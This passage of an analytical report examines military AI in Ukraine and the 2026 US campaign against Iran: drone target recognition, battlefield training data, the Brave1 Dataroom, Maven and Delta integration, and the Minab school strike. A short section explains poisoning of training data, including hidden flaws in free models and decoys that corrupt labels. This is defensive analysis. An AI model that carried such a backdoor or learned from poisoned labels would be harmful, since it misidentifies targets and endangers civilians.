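
The limits of a small onboard computer matter much more when it has to search a whole landscape for a truck than when it has to track one that a pilot has marked, which takes a few seconds. Steckler reports that the best object detectors for small onboard devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene, for example to judge whether a vehicle is abandoned, run far too slowly on such hardware.

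Developers told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that extra computing adds weight and drains power, leaving less for explosives, sensors or range. The camera matters as much as the chip, because any model struggles to detect a target that covers only a few pixels. Good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive for drones that mostly fly only once.

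Even on powerful computers, recognition software misses many targets. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI center, told The Strategist that AI detects about 70 percent of enemy hardware, apparently in video that Delta processes on the ground. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, including Russian tanks in fields. The founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems said that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and that the next version would match the best pilots. But the percentage a model displays beside a vehicle usually measures its confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

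Fog, rain and darkness hide targets from ordinary cameras and impair navigation by camera. A model trained on summer footage may also fail when snow covers the ground. Designers can add other sensors, but each one adds weight and cost.

The enemy also tries to fool the software. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, the Russians repainted aircraft and laid tires on them so they would no longer match the pictures in a drone's memory, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War. CSIS's interviewees disagreed somewhat about how well AI handles deception, describing it as able to see through decoys and camouflage that fool people but also listing decoys among the main things that confuse it. AI can probably recognize some decoys but not others, and retraining probably helps it recognize ones that previously fooled it.

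Telling combatants from civilians is harder than recognizing a tank because the difference often depends on what a person is doing and why. According to its maker, a Ukrainian module called ZIR can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks at 1 kilometer. But soldiers may travel in civilian cars, and refugees in trucks. Russian state broadcaster RT reported in September 2026 that Beskrestnov had said Russian systems could recognize a soldier by the presence of a weapon. This rule would miss soldiers whose rifles are out of view and could mistake a farmer with a shotgun for a soldier. It also would not distinguish between the two armies or protect a surrendering soldier.

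An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* recalls that recognition software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the Ukrainian military concluded that a person had to confirm each target, more for safety than for ethical reasons. A force that cares less about such mistakes can remove that person sooner, which may partly explain why Russia has gone further in doing so with weaker AI.

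### Swarms

In a swarm, drones exchange information, divide up targets and adjust when one of them is lost. Fifty drones launched at once are not a swarm if each has its own pilot or operates independently of the others. Swarming is hard partly because drones usually have to coordinate by radio, which can be jammed, and jamming is the main reason for making them autonomous.

The V2U may avoid the problem by using its camera. Groups of six or seven fly at staggered heights with distinctive markings on their wings, which Bondar infers let each drone recognize its neighbors. When air defenses destroy one, the others take evasive action and regroup. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a night mission in 2025 in which three Ukrainian drones decided among themselves when to strike. This is an advance on the small experiments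 that CSIS had found earlier that year, but it is still far from hundreds of drones dividing up a battlefield.

Announcements are a poor guide to actual capability. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, including one in which a large aircraft would direct ten small drones. Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

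### Encryption and copying

Ukraine locks its trained software to keep Russia from copying it. Private developers must use government computers to train models on the defense ministry's footage, and the finished models leave those computers encrypted. One widely used guidance module, the VGI-9, also requires a PIN code before each mission, so that whoever captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy new drone hardware within weeks and that encryption significantly slows the copying of software, but CSIS does not estimate by how much.

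The computer on the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so defenders could learn which targets the drone was looking for, and that could help them decide what to cover or repaint.

Encryption does little, however, to stop a rival from building its own version. Both sides can start from the same free models, and Russia developed self-targeting drones despite Ukraine's precautions. Encryption best protects what a model gains from retraining on combat footage, and much of that would be of limited use to a rival. A Russian engineer who unlocked a Ukrainian model would learn how to hide from it and might reuse its flight-control code. But the model would be trained to find Russian vehicles, so the engineer would still need thousands of pictures of Ukrainian ones.

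## Battlefield data

Anyone can download a vision model in minutes, but collecting footage of enemy vehicles requires getting a camera close to them. A peacetime army can hardly do this at all, though armies at war do it every day, so current data is among the hardest parts of military AI for a peacetime army to acquire.

### Which records matter

Recognition software learns from labeled images. A label is usually a box that a person draws around an object, with a note of what the object is. Developers need different images for different jobs. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer group that builds military technology, gave CEPA, a Washington think tank, the example of a company making interceptors for Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The company needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and has no use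 for pictures of tanks or trenches.

Thermal video needs its own labels because thermal cameras record heat. Paint that hides a truck by day does little to hide its warm engine at night, and a wreck that looks intact in daylight may be as cold as the ground around it. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard known as "Jack" says that spotting a Shahed from far away and tracking a quadcopter at 200 meters are different problems, each with its own training.

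Flight logs record where a drone was, what its controls were doing and when its radio link failed. Engineers combine them with records of enemy jamming to choose radio frequencies and improve the software that flies the drone after the link fails. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defense firms, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's information on electronic warfare is far more current than anyone in the West understands. She has a financial interest in saying so, but she is probably right, since no Western army has recently fought under such heavy jamming.

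Records of what a strike did are harder to collect, because a second drone has to film the result. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Ukraine's Delta system records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets a day. Engineers can see from a good strike record whether the target was a real tank and whether it drove away afterward. Misses are as useful as hits because they show where the software went wrong, so an archive of each unit's best videos would be poor training data.

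### Why data go stale

Russian crews fit cages, improvised armor and camouflage frames to their vehicles, and CEPA notes that a model trained on older pictures may not recognize a modified tank. Drone designs change every six weeks, according to CUAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. If that is roughly right, a year-old set of pictures of enemy drones is about eight designs behind. Jamming records probably age fastest, because an operator can change frequencies in an afternoon. Pictures of roads and fields age more slowly, though shelling and snow change the terrain too.

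Old data remain partly useful. A tank fitted with a protective cage still has the same hull, so a model already trained to recognize the hull needs fewer new images to learn the cage. An army with a large archive but no new data would start well and then get steadily worse. This also limits what a spy would gain by copying the whole archive. The scarce resource is a daily supply of new footage, which requires drones over the enemy, people who can identify what the footage shows, and a system for getting it to developers.

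Labeling limits this supply more than filming does. "Walrus," another National Guard developer, told Euromaidan Press that good labels matter far more than a good model, and that cleaning data, labeling it and training always take the most time and money. Merlin Hipp, the founder of Lancelot Systems, puts more weight on quantity, saying his company's AI has trained on "millions" of videos. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, stress that operators with combat experience label Ukraine's data. Someone who has spent months hunting Russian artillery can tell a howitzer under a net from a haystack. An army at peace can hire many labelers, but few will have this skill.

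### The Brave1 Dataroom

On January 21, 2026, Ukraine announced the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure computing environment where companies train and test models on combat data. Brave1, the government's defense innovation cluster, created it with the defense and digital ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American company Palantir, whose software it runs on. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the first aim was to build interceptors that autonomously find and destroy incoming drones, because Russia was launching so many drones.

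The Dataroom therefore started with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shaheds, that service members had collected in the field. The images cover different target types, weather, times of day and sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukrainian developers must pass a security check to get access.

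Ukraine lets developers train models on its battlefield data without giving them copies. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, the defense ministry's inspector general, describes how this works on the ministry's training platform. A company submits the code that trains its model and the code that checks the results. The platform runs both on the footage, which the company cannot copy or extract. Major firms audit the platform's security every year. The arrangement protects the data but probably slows the work, since engineers normally find out why a model fails by looking at the images it got wrong.

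On March 12, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov opened Ukraine's battlefield data to allies that wanted to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Avengers Labs, a platform built by the team behind Delta, became the main route for allies. It has more than 5 million labeled frames of tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. Ukraine turns away companies that own businesses in Russia, are under sanctions, or have owners or managers with Russian ties.

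Britain signed up first, on August 24. A month later it invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Ukraine anonymizes the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. A delay of a few weeks would matter little for recognizing tanks but a lot for jamming. Denmark joined on November 18 and will also train models without direct access to the dataset, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Germany had made a data agreement based on Delta in April. DroneXL (2026) found no American equivalent as of late August, although Washington and Kyiv had signed a statement of intent on drones in July.

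By June 11, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using the Dataroom. By late November there were more than 130, and they had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian technology outlet Компьютерное Обозрение that cites the defense ministry. The ministry's count does not show how many of these models are used on real interceptors. The ministry says a Brave1 participant has automated 95 percent of the interception process, but it does not say whether the Dataroom helped.

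Brave1 has since announced that the Dataroom will merge with Avengers Labs, which will become the main environment for training and testing AI for Ukraine's forces, as LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026) reported on November 26. The merger should bring together the interception models and the much larger archive of ground targets.

The public still does not know who owns the Dataroom's data. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) notes that it is unclear from the government's announcements whether Palantir can keep the data or use it elsewhere. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not reuse clients' data for its own purposes, but that was a general policy. Valerii Markus, a Ukrainian serviceman and former chief sergeant, has publicly questioned what Ukraine gets in return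 for its combat data.

Russia has nothing as well organized. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the research group CNA, described its data systems to Euromaidan Press as a "patchwork" that mostly serves higher commands. Russia also relied heavily on Western servers and now has to build its own cloud storage or get it from a partner. It has still fielded self-targeting drones.

### What 9,000 flights a day are worth

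Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air, which record many terabytes of footage a day. If this means 9,000 flights a day of ten minutes each, Ukraine would record 1,500 hours a day. For comparison, the robotaxi company Waymo used 500,000 hours of driving in a 2025 study of how its models improve with more data. The table shows how long Ukraine would take to record that many hours of flying.

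| Source of footage | Flights a day | Hours a day | Time to reach 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ukrainian drones | 9,000 | 1,500 | 333 days |
| Only the video that Delta's AI processes | 3,300 | 550 | 2.5 years |
| A test range in a country at peace | 50 | 8.3 | 164 years |

The middle row is based on the defense ministry's figure of 100,000 video streams a month, counting each stream as one ten-minute flight. Reconnaissance drones often fly for much longer, so the real totals may be several times higher.

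A rich country could close the gap between the first row and the last by paying for 180 ranges that each fly 50 drones a day, which is a lot but possible. The footage would still be much less useful than battlefield footage, because nobody in it would be trying to hide, shoot down the drone or jam its signal.

Hours of footage are a poor measure even of Ukraine's own data. Most footage shows empty fields, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames a second, the 5 million labeled frames in Avengers Labs would make only about 46 hours of video, which Ukraine's drones would record in 45 minutes at the rate assumed above. Labeling them at one minute each would take one person about 83,000 hours, or some 42 years of full-time work. More useful measures would be the number of labeled examples of each target, how recent they are, and how many show the target at night, in snow or partly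 hidden.

### American data

The United States has plenty of sensors and a large budget, but it has been bad at turning sensor data into training data. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy. They quote the chief technology officer of the Naval Surface Forces as saying that the Navy captures "minuscule percentages" of it and so cannot train any sort of model on it.

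The Army's trouble using data is partly organizational. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reported in November that many units are not built to use more data, although Army and industry speakers hoped AI would move intelligence between levels of command faster. More storage will not help a company that has nobody whose job is to save, sort and send its drone footage.

The United States and Israel have combat data, but Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that most of it comes from overhead surveillance and fights against much weaker opponents, and that it cannot replace data from a conventional war fought with many drones. The 2026 campaign against Iran will have added to the US data, but it was not a long ground war in which both sides flew thousands of small drones a day.

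Some of these problems are much harder to fix than others. The Navy could buy storage and hire labelers within a year or two. The Army could create data teams in its units, though finding the people and changing commanders' habits would take longer. More money would not give the United States several years of footage from a war it has not fought, so it can only use substitutes or ask Ukraine for footage.

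### Substitutes for combat data

Simulation is strongest where the physics is well understood. Software can learn to hold a drone on course in wind, or to keep drones apart in a swarm, by crashing virtual drones thousands of times in an afternoon. An executive at Applied Intuition UK, which tested a swarm of eight drones in April 2026, told Janes that simulation is "a key accelerator" in building drone autonomy. His company makes simulation software, but his claim is plausible. Simulation is weaker at predicting what the enemy will do next, because its designers can include only the tricks they have thought of.

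Synthetic data are artificial pictures, for example of a tank model under computer-generated snow. They help most with rare cases, such as a new vehicle that only a few cameras have filmed. Steckler and Winter-Levy judge that synthetic data cannot yet replace real data but are improving rapidly. A program can add a cage to a picture of a tank as soon as its operator has seen one real cage, but the first real picture still has to come from the front.

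In exercises, an army mostly films its own vehicles. This footage can help software recognize friendly vehicles, making it less likely to attack them. To imitate the enemy, Western developers use mockup targets along with satellite images and terrain footage. A mockup can copy a vehicle's shape but not the behavior of a frightened crew. UNITED24 Media mentions videos of drivers swerving and soldiers jumping to escape a drone, behavior that no exercise can safely reproduce.

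Civilian datasets already supply much of the training a military model needs, because both sides start with free models trained on public image collections and retrain them. These collections cover cars, trucks, roads and people very well. They may even train a model to recognize ambulances and buses better than a combat archive does, which matters for sparing civilians. But they contain few thermal images of armored vehicles and no images of decoys introduced in the past month.

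Ukraine's data is the best substitute for armies that expect to fight Russia and lack battlefield data of their own. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* lists access to universities, researchers and technology companies as what Britain provides in exchange. In a war with Russia, Denmark would face much the same tanks and drones that Ukrainian cameras film every day. A navy preparing for a war with China would learn far less from this footage, since it needs pictures of Chinese ships and aircraft over open water. Ukraine also keeps the footage, so an ally cannot continue updating its models with it if Kyiv ends the arrangement.

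The biggest change in how hard battlefield data is to acquire may come from general-purpose models. A large vision model trained on a wide range of ordinary pictures can often recognize a new object after a handful of examples, where a small detector needs thousands. Such models run too slowly on a cheap drone, but on a server behind the front they could label new footage for a person to check, producing the training set for the drone's smaller model. If checking takes ten seconds a frame instead of a minute, 5 million frames take 7 years of work instead of 42. The large model still needs footage, so it reduces the work of labeling much more than the need for cameras near the enemy.

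Together, these substitutes could probably give a well-funded army at peace a decent detector for large vehicles within a year. The army would still enter a war with software that had not been trained on its enemy's latest tricks. How much this matters depends on how many weeks the army needs to collect footage, label it, retrain the model and load the new version onto its drones. It can practice this cycle in peacetime, in exercises where one side changes its camouflage every week.

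### Deception and poisoned data

Most of the known deception in Ukraine, such as the tires placed on Russian bombers, is meant to fool models that have already been trained. Each trick works only until the other side retrains its software, which is another reason that data become outdated.

Data poisoning corrupts the examples that a model learns from. Ukraine's checks on owners and managers should keep out firms with known Russian ties, and a developer who only submits code has no obvious way to change the labels. Labelers can change them, so a careless or hostile labeler could do more harm. Someone could also plant a hidden flaw in a popular free model, and retraining it on combat footage might not remove the flaw.

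The enemy can also poison data without hacking a computer, because it controls much of what the cameras see. If Russian units put decoys where Ukrainian drones film every day, and labelers mark the decoys as tanks, the next model will learn that such decoys are tanks, and crews will waste drones on them. Russian units could also make working vehicles look like wrecks, and recognition software already struggles to tell the two apart.

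Poisoning 5 million frames this way would be very hard, but the newest equipment appears in the fewest pictures. If 50 of an archive's 500 pictures of a new air-defense vehicle show a decoy, a tenth of the model's training data on that vehicle comes from the decoy. A force that retrains quickly to keep up with the enemy has less time to catch such mistakes. Keeping data fresh therefore partly conflicts with keeping it reliable, and a force has to decide how much time to spend checking.

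Strike records offer one of the best checks on image labels. A tank full of ammunition burns very differently from a plywood decoy, so a labeler who sees film of the strike can correct the labels on earlier pictures. This works only if someone attacked and filmed the target. A real vehicle that crews had dismissed as a wreck would keep its wrong label.

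## Joining sensors, software and weapons into one system

Fresh, well-labeled data does an army little good if it sits in a program that the people choosing targets cannot open. Systems integration gets the data to them. Part of that work is programming, which money and better tools can speed up. Much of the rest is getting agreement on who may connect what to what. Maven and Delta both date from 2017 and took most of a decade to reach large-scale use.

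Suppose a reconnaissance crew's video program has to send a tank's position to an artillery crew's tablet. The programs need a network between them and a common message format. They also have to interpret the data in the same way, which is easier to get wrong. If one measures height from sea level and the other from the ground, the message will arrive without any error but put the target in the wrong place. The owner of each program also has to permit the connection.

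### Why the work grows so fast

When engineers join systems pair by pair, each new system needs a link to every system already there. Connecting n systems this way takes up to n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 links, or 435 for 30 systems. With a common standard, each system needs only one adapter, which is software that translates between its own format and the common one.

| Systems | Links, joined pair by pair | Adapters, with a common standard |
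|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 30 | 435 | 30 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

The difference is even greater for upkeep. If each of the 30 systems has its software changed four times a year, and each change could break any of that system's 29 links, engineers have to make 3,480 link checks a year. With a common standard, they have to make 120 adapter checks.

The 435 links are an upper limit, since some pairs of systems, such as a weather service and a torpedo, have no reason to exchange data. A standard also takes work to set up, since somebody has to choose it and every maker has to adopt it. A later change to the standard can disrupt all 30 systems at once. A standard also cannot remove every difference between machines. Ukrainian gunners fire shells with propellant charges from many countries, and these do not all behave alike. Kostiuk and colleagues report that updates to Kropyva,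 the mapping and fire-control program on the gunners' tablets, can include corrections for the common national variants.

### Secrecy, ownership and bandwidth

Some connections depend more on security approval than on software. The US military keeps information of different secrecy levels on separate networks, so connecting a program on one network to a database on another can require a controlled gateway and a security official's approval. GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* reports that Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, told a conference in Tampa that his command's toughest challenge with AI is adoption. He meant working out how to use AI properly, in the right "enclave" (a closed-off part of a network) and with access to the material it needs. An official from US Strategic Command said at the same event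 that the command was still working to set up a registry of its AI models and of who may use them.

Data rights are the contract terms that determine who may see, use and change a system's software and the data it produces. An army that bought a radar without the rights to its interface may have to pay whatever the maker charges to build every adapter. The maker gains from keeping the interface closed, because a customer who cannot connect a rival's product is less likely to buy one. It may also have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding blame when someone else's software causes a crash. Reorganizing the Pentagon's buying offices does not resolve these data rights issues, and Steckler notes that it does not ensure that systems bought by the Army, Navy and Air Force can fight together.

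Even after everyone has approved a link, radio bandwidth limits what it can carry. A modest video stream might use 2 megabits per second. A message giving a target's type, position and time might take 1,000 bytes, so one second of video uses as much capacity as 250 messages. If software on a drone or at a nearby command post finds a tank in the video and sends only the message, the system can keep working over a link too weak for video. However, the people who receive the message cannot look at the picture and notice that the tank is a decoy.

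Operators can also be too overloaded to use a connection between systems. The Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones failed partly because the drone could not launch as quickly as the helicopter or fly in the same weather. Steckler also blames poor cockpit integration, which forced already overloaded crews to troubleshoot the connection and take their eyes off the Apache's own sensors.

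### Maven, from drone video to a targeting system

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter against the project, and Palantir took over.

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is both a recognition program and a shared workspace for planning strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how it combines satellite imagery, radar, reports from human sources and other feeds. Officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program instead of several, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The software can also suggest targets, help rank them and help choose munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for it.

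According to Steckler, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government, said the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 after Claude was added to the system and streamlined the operators' work. The agency helps run Maven, so the official had an interest in its success. The figures also do not come from a controlled comparison, and staff may have worked faster for other reasons, such as practice or the pressure of a war. "Processing" a target could mean anything from confirming an old entry on a list to building a new case from scratch.

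A system can be fast without being accurate. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published those data in 2024, and the software has probably improved since.

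Maven's connections have proved harder to replace than any single model. Hours before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but Central Command used it in the strikes anyway. Olson (2026) wrote in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that Claude was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, by May the Pentagon had cleared eight suppliers of frontier models for its most secret networks, up from one. This makes the military less dependent on any one supplier, but engineers still have to connect each new model to Maven's data and check how it behaves there.

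Maven's spread through the services is harder to trace. *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, an article on the little-known website Developments Today, reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal program and told every branch to adopt it by September 2026. If so, Maven took about nine years to go from an experiment to a standard tool.

### Faster targeting in the Iran war

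The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. At the reported peak rate of 5,000 a day, staff could have processed all of them in less than three days. If the official's figure is even roughly right, the speed of processing targets no longer limited the campaign. The limit may instead have been aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting.

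Most of the widely quoted 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours were probably already on a US list rather than newly found by software. Former officials told Albergotti that the US had compiled its list of fixed Iranian targets over decades and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving ones. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also disputes some descriptions of Claude's part. The software probably helped officers to sort the listed targets, match them to weapons and put them in order, which saves a lot of time.

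Steckler judges that the faster targeting has brought no strategic success and has not changed how America fights. He compares it with Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs was a notoriously poor measure of success. A defender of Maven could answer that software is not responsible for a war's aims and that a slower campaign might have gone worse, though the second claim cannot be tested. Either way, the number of targets processed or struck is evidence only of Maven's speed. People who cite it as evidence of military success need to show what the strikes achieved.

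A faster system also leaves less time to check each target unless an army adds reviewers. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each target, 1,000 targets take 167 hours and 5,000 take 833, which is about 70 people working twelve-hour shifts. A large headquarters could staff that. But ten minutes may be enough only to confirm that a target matches its record, not to find out whether the record is wrong.

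### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the campaign, an airstrike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Pentagon investigators made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, which a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to *The Washington Post* in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

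The school stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian naval base. The *Times* found from satellite images that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The sources agree that American targeting records still classed the building as military.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* report that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the site several times afterward, but nobody updated the database. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

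That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in information. The US government's audit office, GAO, concluded in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that it did not meet the military's needs. The Defense Intelligence Agency was already planning a replacement called MARS. By October 2024 MARS was running about a year late and awaiting approval for the Pentagon's classified network, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later reported that the program's chief expected it to be fully operational in early 2026. The Decoder's summary, written after the strike, describes the changeover as years behind schedule.

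OODA Loop explains why replacing a database such as MIDB can take so long. Hundreds of applications, some decades old, depend on its data. Engineers have to test each application's link to the new system, and somebody has to document which sources of intelligence count as authoritative. Meanwhile, the old database has to keep running because forces depend on it every day.

The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.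 Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, has said he believes a person made the final decision.

These accounts are fairly consistent. People put the wrong label in the database, or left it there, long before the war. Maven then appears to have carried the label into a list of recommended targets, where staff working very quickly trusted it too much. As far as is publicly known, no AI misidentified an image of a school as a base. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so this account rests largely on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect the software and others their colleagues.

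Missing links were not the only reported problem. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. An official quoted by KEYT described failures going back years and involving several layers.

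Better integration could still have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI might have caught the error, since an ordinary internet search or a careful comparison of old and new satellite images would have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against public maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. This seems a cheap and sensible use of AI, although the flags won't help if commanders can dismiss them to save time.

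### Delta

Kostiuk and colleagues trace Delta, Ukraine's equivalent of Maven, to Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that also flew some of Ukraine's early reconnaissance drones. Between 2015 and 2019, its members built tools that combined drone video, locations and unit reports on ordinary phones and tablets. Delta started in 2017 as a digital map with no security approval and little official backing. Ukrainians tried it in international exercises, and in 2019 it received a NATO qualification for interoperability, meaning it could exchange data with allied systems.

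The full-scale invasion made Delta essential because Russian strikes on fixed command posts forced Ukrainian commanders to spread out. In 2022 Delta combined reports from drones, artillery observers and intelligence units into one map of friendly and enemy positions. Adoption was still uneven. Many units got around incompatible programs by taking a screenshot in one and sending it through another, which meant someone had to retype the coordinates.

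The defense ministry formally authorized Delta in 2023, and it reached every level of the forces in August 2025, eight years after it began. Delta now consists of connected modules. Vezha handles drone video, Mission Control assigns drone flights and prevents conflicts between them, Target Hub tracks each target from discovery onward, and another module carries encrypted messages. Other developers connect their own software to Delta, which in effect makes it the common standard in the arithmetic above.

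Drone makers increasingly have to feed data into Ukraine's Delta system, because video that stays on a pilot's screen helps only one crew. In Delta, the same video can also help warn nearby units, direct artillery, show a commander whether a strike worked and later train a model. Mission Control can keep drones apart only if it has a record of all of them. The buyer has to require makers to connect their drones, since each maker pays for its own adapter while the rest of the force gets most of the benefit. Ukraine can do this more easily than most countries because hundreds of small firms compete for its orders and none is indispensable.

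The main gain from joining sensors, software and weapons is speed. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Armor, a program for tank crews and indirect fire, aims to cut coordination time from more than 25 minutes to between 5 and 7. They also credit satellite links with bringing the time from detecting a target to firing on it below five minutes. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 12.5 kilometers in 25 minutes and 2.5 in five, so the time saved often determines whether it is still within reach.

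Delta's main foreign dependency is Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Ukraine had about 5,000 terminals in spring 2022 and as many as 200,000 by October 2025. SpaceX decides where they work and how much bandwidth they get. OneWeb, a European-controlled alternative, expected to have 5,000 to 10,000 terminals in Ukraine, but its equipment is bulkier and its network cannot carry enough video for Ukraine's drone crews. Starlink is a chokepoint as well as a bottleneck because SpaceX can see the terminals and switch them off. Ukrainian units have reduced the danger by combining Starlink with mobile networks, radio relays and local processing, so they can keep working, with less video, when the connection fails.

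### When the boats collided

Maven and Delta mostly connect software to other software. Systems that control vehicles must also work with engines and steering, and avoid collisions. In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which revealed the accident that August, also described a test some weeks earlier in which a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea.

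A person familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying that software. The accidents illustrate how products that may each work alone can fail when connected, and how hard it then is to determine who is at fault, since each company can blame another. Two accidents are too few to show how often such boats fail, and tests are partly meant to find faults.

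Integration is a milder problem for small drones. According to Steckler, making rapidly changing AI software work on Ukraine's handmade, 3D-printed and factory-built drones takes hours of engineering.

### Would AI coding agents make integration cheap?

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little human help, are well suited to much of the work of integration. An agent can read the documentation of two systems, write an adapter, generate thousands of test messages and fix the adapter when a format changes. It can also work through old code whose programmers have retired, which would help with the hundreds of applications that depend on MIDB.

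Agents could weaken the case for a common standard. If they can write and update adapters with almost no effort, maintaining 435 separate links becomes feasible, and an army could connect its systems without waiting for 30 makers to agree. Closed formats would also protect vendors less, because an agent could often work out a format from sample messages. Vendors could respond by encrypting the messages or enforcing contracts that forbid reverse engineering, so owning a format would still matter, though less than before.

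The time agents save depends on how much of the delay comes from programming. The table gives invented but plausible figures, in weeks, for joining two systems in two forces that differ only in how quickly their officials give approval.

| Step | Slow approvals, today | Slow approvals, with agents | Fast approvals, today | Fast approvals, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the adapter | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
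| Testing it | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Security approval | 20 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreeing on access and rights | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Total weeks | 52 | 39.5 | 14 | 5.5 |

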